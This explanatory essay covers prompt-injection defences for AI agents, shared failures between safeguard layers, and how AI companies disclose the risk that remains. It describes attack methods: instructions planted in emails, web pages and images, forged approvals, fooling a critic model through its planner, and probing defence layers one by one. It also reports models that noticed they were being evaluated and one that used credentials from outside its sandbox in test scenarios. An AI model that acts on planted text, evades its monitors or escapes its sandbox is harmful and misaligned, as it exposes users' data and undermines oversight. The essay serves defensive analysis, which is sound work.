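A model judging such cases can be manipulated in the same ways as the model it supervises, so Xiang and colleagues would give the judge only narrow, structured input. In their architecture, one component writes a plan and a policy, another approves them, a third proposes actions, and a fourth checks each action against the policy. The approving model would receive the new billing address but not the documentation page, where an attacker could have written text aimed at that model.

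Xiang and colleagues apply the same idea to planted instructions. Developers usually train a model to ignore malicious instructions, which requires it to recognise them. Under Xiang and colleagues' proposal, the model would instead list every instruction it intends to follow, without having to decide which are malicious. Ordinary software would then trace each one to its source by comparing it with the user's request and the outside material. In the inbox example, the list would include "forward the inbox to this address", the software would trace it to an email, and the system could block it or ask the user.

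This works only if the list is complete. An attacker could tell the model to leave out the malicious instruction, though Xiang and colleagues point out that this request is also an instruction and should appear on the list. They expect it to be easier to train models to list instructions faithfully than to ignore every malicious one, but they call this a hypothesis. Comparing texts could also miss an instruction that the model reworded.

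Another proposal uses a model to write a small program that checks a web page before the agent relies on it. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only the contents of the revenue cell in the right table, and only if they consist of digits and punctuation. A planted paragraph, however persuasive, then has no effect on the answer, but a false number in the cell would still get through.

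Xiang and colleagues aim to defeat attacks that take little effort and make the rest harder to carry out. They don't claim that their proposals would make an agent perfectly secure, and they report no tests of them. Chrome's critic is a commercial design along similar lines, and Parker claims only that web content can't poison it "directly". An attacker who fools the planner still has some indirect influence on the critic, because the planner chooses the actions that the critic reviews.

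### Independent and shared failures

The case for layers is often a matter of multiplication. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, all three miss only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%,

or one attack in 1,000. This would be an excellent result from three mediocre safeguards.

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from one weakness that all three share. Attacks that exploit the weakness make up 5% of the total, and they pass every layer. Each layer also misses another 5% of the total, scattered independently among the remaining attacks. The share that passes all three is

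0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 5%.

The three layers together now miss 50 times as many attacks as before, although each is individually as good as it was. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the miss rate at 5%. Removing the weakness from one of the three would reduce it to about 0.3%, assuming that layer then caught those attacks as reliably as it catches others. A company with three similar filters would therefore gain more from replacing one with a different kind than from adding a fourth like them.

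Layers can also fail together because some attackers are better than others. Suppose a system has three layers, 90% of attacks are crude, and 10% are skilled. If each layer misses 1% of crude attacks and 91% of skilled ones, it misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the layers fail independently for each kind of attack, about 7.5% of all attacks get past all three, and nearly all of those are skilled. A company that measured each layer on mixed traffic and multiplied the miss rates would expect only 0.1% to get through.

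Anthropic's study of dangerous commands in Claude Code offers a small piece of real evidence that even safeguards as different as a person and a model don't always fail independently. If the classifier and the human testers had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught six. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, presumably because a command that looks harmless to one tends to look harmless to the other.

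Multiplication also makes no sense unless every layer has a chance to stop the attack. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers, such as its memory and its tools, and argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on today's email doesn't help if an attacker planted a false note in the agent's long-term memory last month. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and by how quickly the attacks take effect. Of the 28 categories, seven had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but a company with three safeguards could easily find that only one applies to a given attack.

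### Two models with the same blind spots

A language model guarding another is likely to share some of its weaknesses. Both probably learned from much the same text, and developers often build them from the same base model, as Google did with Chrome's planner and critic. The developer may also have trained both on the same collection of known attacks, which leaves them unprepared for the same new ones. If both read the attacker's email, one passage can influence both. If the email contains a forged approval that nobody can check, the second model has no more information than the first.

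Choosing a guard from a different company should help with some of these problems, since the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed seldom worked on a second model. However, those attacks were aimed at a single model, and an attacker who knows there are two will look for text that fools both.

A payment limit has weaknesses, but an attacker normally can't exploit them by writing more persuasively, so it shares few weaknesses with the model. But if the agent can edit the limit, an attacker who fools the model defeats both protections.

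An attacker gains a great deal if he can test the layers separately. Suppose three independent layers each let through one text in ten. An attacker who has to pass all three together needs about 1,000 attempts on average (10 × 10 × 10). If he can tell when he has passed each layer, and so work on them one at a time, he may need only about 30 (10 + 10 + 10).

The comparison with a lock somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because a single text has to pass every layer, and changing it to pass one may make it fail another. An email bland enough to escape every filter may also be too bland to persuade the agent. Still, a product that reports which layer rejected a request, or how confident its filter was, gives attackers information they can use, as Nasr and colleagues' search did. Developers should also test the complete product against an attacker who adapts to it, because testing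 each layer separately reveals little about how the layers fail together.

### When the request itself is the harm

The layered argument assumes that something outside the model can limit the damage, but for some requests very little can. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon and it answers correctly, the answer itself is harmful. The model hasn't called a tool that a reference monitor could check or made a payment that a spending limit could cap. Asking the user for confirmation wouldn't help either, because the user is the attacker.

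Anthropic developed its constitutional classifiers for cases that no fixed rule can handle. The constitution is a written description of which kinds of content to allow and which to block. Anthropic uses language models to generate many examples from it, then trains the classifiers on them to screen both what users ask and what the model answers. A list of forbidden words would be a poor substitute, because a student's question about industrial chemistry may use the same words as a question about weapons.

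These classifiers are model-level safeguards that back up another one, the model's own training to refuse. A jailbreak that disguises a request could get past both for the same reason. Screening the answer helps, since a dangerous answer may be recognisable even when the question looked innocent. The provider can also close an account after repeated attempts, but it can't retrieve an answer that someone has already copied. The people at risk never agreed to take that risk, so the accepted-loss standard is very hard to meet here, and no one can offer a guarantee.

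OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI also restricts access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group. Refusal depends on the model judging the request correctly, whereas ordinary software can enforce the access restriction by checking who is asking, however cleverly the request is worded.

The two protections mostly apply to different people, so their failure rates don't multiply. A member of the public who gets past the refusals doesn't need to pass the vetting if the public version still has the underlying ability. Someone who passes the vetting meets fewer refusals, and so does a thief who steals that person's login. OpenAI can sandbox the commands that Astra runs on the company's machines, but not attack code that a user copies and runs elsewhere.

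## Reporting the risk that remains

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all expect some attacks to get past their safeguards. In security engineering, residual risk is the risk that remains after all protections are in place. People need an accurate description of a loss to knowingly accept it, and "blocks 99% of attacks" is a poor one.

### What a residual-risk statement contains

Suppose the maker of an email assistant has tested it and wants to tell buyers what could still go wrong. This version may forward mail anywhere inside the buyer's company. With invented results, an honest statement might look like this:

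| Entry | Email assistant, version 3 |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Strangers who can email the user, can practise on their own account, and want to get false payment instructions to the finance department |
| Attacker in the test | A program that saw every tool call and rewrote its email after each failure |
| Attempts allowed | 100 in each of 200 scenarios |
| Success with the filter on | 0.5% of attempts; at least one success in 24 scenarios (12%) |
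| Success with the filter off | 3% of attempts; at least one success in 60 scenarios (30%) |
| Uncertainty | With the filter on, the true share of scenarios is probably between 8% and 17%, for attackers like this one |
| Ordinary work | 88% of tasks completed with the filter on, 91% with it off |
| Reach | Reads 30 days of mail; forwards only inside the company |
| After a failure | The seller suspends the assistant and tells the buyer within a day; the bank may be able to recall a payment |
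| Who carries the loss | The seller refunds up to $5,000 per incident; the buyer bears the rest |

The two attack success rates with the filter on come from the same test, but one is 24 times the other. A brochure that quoted only the 0.5% rate would be accurate but would mislead a buyer whose attackers can try 100 times.

The distinction easily gets lost when other people summarise a test. In its summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injection in coding, with the note "200 attempts/scenario". The summary doesn't make clear whether 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which attackers succeeded within 200 attempts or the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The first would mean that the model is very robust. The second would mean that an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed about 56% of the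 time, if the attempts were independent.

The entry on ordinary work is needed because an agent that refuses every task would score perfectly on security while doing no useful work. A buyer also needs the entry on reach to turn an attack success rate into an expected loss.

For the newest models, it would also be useful to report whether the model seemed to recognise the test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar finding from OpenAI, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Neither company was writing specifically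 about prompt injection, but a model that suspects a test could well be warier of planted text than it would be in ordinary use. Fiu, the assistant in the public email challenge, became warier in this way when the emails piled up.

### How the companies' disclosures compare

AI companies publish most of their test results in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. They also describe their defences in posts about particular products. The table compares one of Anthropic's system cards with posts by OpenAI and Google on how they protect Atlas and Workspace.

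| Document | Attacker in the tests | Published success rates | Safeguards on and off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A tool that revises its injections, with up to 200 attempts | Per attempt, and per goal or scenario | Results for both |
| OpenAI's Atlas post, December 2025 | A trained model that revises its injections in a simulator | None | No rates to compare |
| Google's Workspace post, 2026 | Simulated attacks, including variants of known ones | None | Google tests both but gives no results |

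Of the three documents, only Anthropic's card would let a buyer estimate a loss. OpenAI also covers the subject in its system cards, not just in the Atlas post. The card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers prompt injection and jailbreaks in separate sections. This is sensible, because a single "robustness" score would combine attacks by the user with attacks on the user.

The Sonnet 4.6 card doesn't state how many goals the computer-use test covered. Progress is also hard to follow from one card to the next because the tests change. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, for instance, relied partly on a new benchmark. New tests are necessary when old ones become too easy, but running both old and new tests for one release would let readers tell whether results improved because the model got better or because the test changed.

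Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5's agent behaviour in Claude Code and computer use without the extra safeguards that its products have. Those results are useful to developers who build on the model without those safeguards. People who use the finished products also need results with the safeguards on, or they have to guess how much protection the safeguards add.

A number also means little unless someone has said beforehand what number would be too high. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi makes this complaint about Anthropic's biological-weapons tests. Scores rose, but the company decided they had not crossed its threshold, and he wants to know what score would have. Similarly, if prompt injection attackers succeed in half of the computer-use goals and the company releases the model anyway, a reader should be able to find out whether 60% would have stopped the release.

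No system card can complete the statement for every buyer. Anthropic doesn't know which tools a customer will connect to Claude, how much money the agent will control, or how the customer's contracts handle losses. The company that deploys the agent has to supply that information.

### No successful attacks in n attempts

Even a complete statement can mislead people who misread its figures, and zero is the easiest figure to misread. To find the highest success rate p that a clean test of n independent attempts leaves plausible, set the probability that they all fail to 5%:

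(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one test in 20 would produce no successes. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The 0.05% limit for the 6,000 emails sent to Fiu is 3/6,000. Supporting a claim that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds would take three million failed attempts.

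The number of independent trials in a test isn't always obvious. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against Claude Code's auto mode and none succeeded, which gives an upper limit of about 0.4% per attempt. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the number of independent trials is closer to 72 than 720, and the limit is about 4%. A buyer whose tasks differ from those scenarios should assume a limit of at least 4%.

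A single success also raises the upper limit only slightly, to about 4.7/n. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Mythos Preview, attackers succeeded in one of 148 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. The upper limits are 3.2% and 2.0% respectively, so the test can't show whether the safeguards made any difference to this model.

More importantly, the rule covers only attackers like those in the test. About 2,000 people wrote to Fiu. Suppose that one attacker in 10,000 knows a trick that always works. There is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 knew it, in which case the challenge would have ended with the same score. Yet an attacker who did know it would get a company's secrets on the first attempt. More emails from the same sort of people would do little to rule out such a trick, but hiring a few very good attackers might.

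### One trick counted thousands of times

A large number of successful attacks can be just as misleading. A vendor that retrains its agent on the injections an automated attacker finds can advertise that it has collected thousands of them.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of injections gives a safer agent. It used two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which each train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. Both tools attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and found 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282.

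The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, and attacked both copies in three ways that the training had not included. Two were searches that could make about 250 attempts at each task. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most successful attack hijacked it in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

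There were only 40 tasks, so these percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks. If both copies were equally vulnerable, a gap of eight tasks or more would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. The figures therefore overstate how often attackers would succeed on ordinary work.

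He and colleagues found the same pattern in three of four comparisons, but only one of the four showed a large difference. With Llama 3.1 8B, after reinforcement learning, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 11 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in ten. After training by imitation, in which the model copies recorded examples of good behaviour, the counts were eight and six. With Qwen3-4B and imitation, the PISmith copy did better, with five tasks hijacked to RL-Hammer's six. PISmith's collection for Llama was also barely larger than RL-Hammer's, at 1,783 injections to 1,671. The evidence that a much bigger collection can make an agent weaker therefore rests mainly on one comparison. The study better supports a more modest claim, that the number of working attacks poorly predicts how robust an agent will be after training on them.

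The researchers attribute this to the tools getting stuck on a few techniques. Once a tool has fooled the agent by claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps earning its reward by rewording the claim. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker satisfied such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), which introduces another automated attacker, makes the same criticism of diversity scores and argues for counting how many distinct ways of building an injection succeed.

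To test the explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced each tool's descriptions to a list of basic techniques, then had another model grade, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of attacks that the tools had not produced. The score for RL-Hammer's list for Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score stopped improving after the second of nine checks, although the tool kept collecting attacks.

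They also built an attacker that earns an extra reward when a working injection uses a technique missing from the list. Its list reached about 0.6. The attacker found 8,299 working injections, more than either rival. After Qwen3-4B was retrained with the same reinforcement learning, attackers succeeded against it in only eight of the 40 tasks. So a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The researchers have not compared the grader's scores with human judgement, and they don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the difference.

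The study also shows why a statement of remaining risk needs figures on ordinary work. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's collection left Llama open to attack in only 15% of the 40 tasks, a better result than reinforcement learning gave. But the share of ordinary tasks it completed with no attacker present fell from 40% to 15%. The model became harder to hijack partly by becoming much less useful. Help Net Security suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered, how the agent did against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job.

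### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

Users may get a list of limits and a general warning instead of such figures, as they did when OpenAI launched the Atlas browser on 21 October 2025. The browser's agent mode can click and type on websites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's help page listed some firm limits; for example, the agent could not download files or use saved passwords. OpenAI added that these efforts don't remove every risk and that "users should still use caution and monitor ChatGPT activities when using agent mode".

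Willison (2025) wrote that day that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. He wanted a detailed explanation of how OpenAI dealt with prompt injection, but the launch post mostly referred readers to the July system card for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, answered the next day in a post on X. Willison (2025) quotes and discusses most of it in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey wrote that attackers might hide instructions in websites or emails, with aims ranging from influencing a purchase to stealing private data or login details. He listed OpenAI's protections, including attack exercises before launch, training that rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and systems to detect and block attacks. He also called prompt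 injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to put significant time and resources into it.

Compared with the example statement, the answer covers the threat model fairly well. It names the channels and the attackers' goals, and it assumes determined attackers. It also partly covers what happens after a failure, since Stuckey described a rapid-response system for identifying and blocking new attack campaigns. Willison liked this part because a company that sees all of its users' traffic can stop a new attack sooner, though not in time for the first victims. But the passages he quotes don't give success rates, the number of attempts or a comparison with the safeguards off. A user could learn from them that the risk was real, but not whether it was closer to one task in ten or one in a million.

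The advice was the most useful part of the answer. Stuckey recommended the logged-out mode for tasks that don't need the user's accounts, and said that asking the agent to put ingredients in a shopping basket is generally safer than asking it to review the user's emails and do whatever is needed. He also described a "Watch Mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user switches to another tab. Willison tried this on GitHub and on a bank's website, and both times the agent continued after he switched to another application. He tested only two sites on one day, which doesn't show that the feature never worked, but Stuckey's precise description was valuable because it let an outsider check the safeguard within hours.

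Stuckey said his long-term goal was for people to trust the agent as they would their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". Willison replied that he lets a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face consequences for abusing his trust. An agent faces no such consequences, so anyone reporting its risks has to name the person or company that does.

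### Who needs to know what

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, treats agent security as a shared responsibility in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief distinguishes developers, who build the models; deployers, who offer agents to users; companies that supply tools and the software around the model; third parties, such as shops whose sites the agents visit; and users. It recommends specific security guidance for each group, covering the layers that group controls.

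The same principle applies to disclosure. A deployer decides what the agent may reach, so it needs the developer's success rates for each channel, with and without safeguards, and prompt notice when a new model version changes them. For example, thezvi writes that OpenAI reported it had found regressions in GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks and had adjusted which risky requests the model refuses. A tool supplier has to tell the deployer what data its tool can read, what it can change and whether it can contact the outside world, because the Forum says these determine a tool's risk. A user mostly needs to know what the agent can do in the user's name, which of those actions can't be undone, how to withdraw a permission, and who pays.

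Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for managed agents tells deployers that the model's behaviour is not a security control. The documentation warns that an agent may try another route after it meets a block, and recommends limiting network access to the destinations the agent needs.

The Forum's brief says less about people who neither provide nor use the product. An attacker might, for example, steal an email that a friend sent to the user. Nobody will send that friend a residual-risk statement, so the companies and the user have to limit the risk on her behalf.

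Users do receive warnings, but a warning can serve to shift blame to them rather than inform them. A fair test is whether they can act on it with reasonable effort. "Use logged-out mode when you don't need your accounts" passes, because it takes one click and removes most of what an attacker could steal. "Monitor the agent" does much worse, because having to watch every click defeats the purpose of using an agent, and watching may not prevent the harm. Security researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, hid instructions in an image, too faint for a person to see, and Perplexity's Comet browser followed them. A user who watched closely might have noticed the agent opening a strange page, but by then it could already have sent out private data.

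Willison calls it an unfair burden to delegate such security decisions to users. The Frontier Model Forum is more sympathetic to letting them choose, because users differ in skill and willingness to take risks. It also acknowledges that a failure does more damage when a user has granted more permissions, and warns that approval steps that people ignore or click through may create only "the illusion of oversight". Both positions have some force, because a programmer who gives an agent a spare computer and an empty mailbox has made a real choice, which is probably not true of someone who clicked "I understand" to get past a launch screen.

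Who pays for losses also affects how good the safeguards will be. Suppose a better filter would cost the seller $1 per user a year and prevent an average of $5 in losses. If users bear the losses, the seller saves money by leaving the filter out, unless customers can see the difference and go elsewhere. If the seller refunds the losses, it saves $4 per user by installing the filter. A warning that moves the whole loss to users therefore weakens the seller's reason to fix the problem, even if the warning is accurate.

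### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case explains why test results justify releasing an agent, which a list of the results alone does not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries developed the method, and AI researchers have recently begun to debate how to apply it to the most capable models.

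*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, contains the kind of material a developer could use to build a safety case. It describes OpenAI's protections over the life of a model. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When staff begin to use a model internally, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale, and it has a process for responding to incidents and disclosing them. A safety case would connect each of these protections to a claim about a particular use, and each claim to evidence that a critic could examine.

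For the email assistant, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for forwarding operational messages within one company. The argument could rest on three smaller claims:

1. Even if an attacker controls the model completely, no message leaves the company. The evidence is the mail server's configuration and a test in which engineers replaced the model with a program that tried to send mail outside.
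2. A false payment instruction that reaches the finance department rarely leads to a payment. The evidence is a record of staff phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details.
3. The model and its filter keep such instructions rare. The evidence is the success rate of 12% of scenarios after 100 attempts.

Writing the argument out this way makes clear what each safeguard has to achieve. The first claim doesn't depend on the model, so it remains true even if someone discovers a new injection. The third doesn't require a very low attack success rate, because the second provides further protection. If the finance department stopped making its phone calls, the argument would depend on the third claim alone, and the company would need evidence of a far lower rate. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts by attackers as good as the real ones, and few companies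 could arrange such a test.

The argument also holds only "in a given context", so it may no longer hold when the context changes. For example, connecting a calendar to the assistant may let messages leave the company through invitations, which would make the first claim false. The owner therefore has to revise the case before turning the calendar on.

A weakness of the method is that the people who write the case usually want to release the product. They can choose favourable evidence, or break a doubtful claim into smaller ones that each sound reasonable. It helps if they state in advance what result would defeat each claim, and if someone who gains nothing from the release can reject the argument. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, which evaluates AI models, all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. Outside testers can find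 failures this way, but they would have the power to reject the argument only if the company agreed to wait for their decision.

### Objections to publishing the figures

Some details of a defence help attackers, as the filters' confidence scores did in the study of twelve defences. A working injection helps them even more because they can copy it. Developers have good reason to withhold both, at least until they have fixed the problem.

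Publishing a tool's success rate gives attackers little help. An attacker who learns that the tool succeeded in 12% of scenarios still has to find an injection that works, and he could have estimated the rate by experimenting. Most buyers can't do that because they don't have the staff to run 20,000 attacks. Keeping the rate secret therefore leaves them worse informed than the attacker. The objection that publication helps attackers is stronger for results by channel, because criminals who read that attacks succeed ten times as often through screenshots as through code will know where to start. A developer could give those results to deployers first and publish them after a delay. The delay shouldn't be indefinite, because attackers who try several channels will find the weakest one anyway.

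The second objection is that people will use a single number to compare products tested in different ways. This problem arises even with figures from one company. Help Net Security reported on 10 November 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 21% of Anthropic's test scenarios. Two weeks later, Exame reported a rate of 12.7% for the same model in Siren, an Anthropic evaluation of the same kind of behaviour. A reader who compared the two figures might think Anthropic had nearly halved the rate, when the model had not changed. The tests probably used different scenarios or counted different acts as misuse.

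Both sets of results put Mythos 5 well above Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 well above Mythos 5.2. Comparisons within one test can therefore be informative even when the percentages don't carry over to another. Buyers will compare products whether or not companies publish figures, and without figures they have only advertising to compare. An outside laboratory would give them better evidence if it attacked several products with the same tools and number of attempts, and with the usual safeguards switched on.
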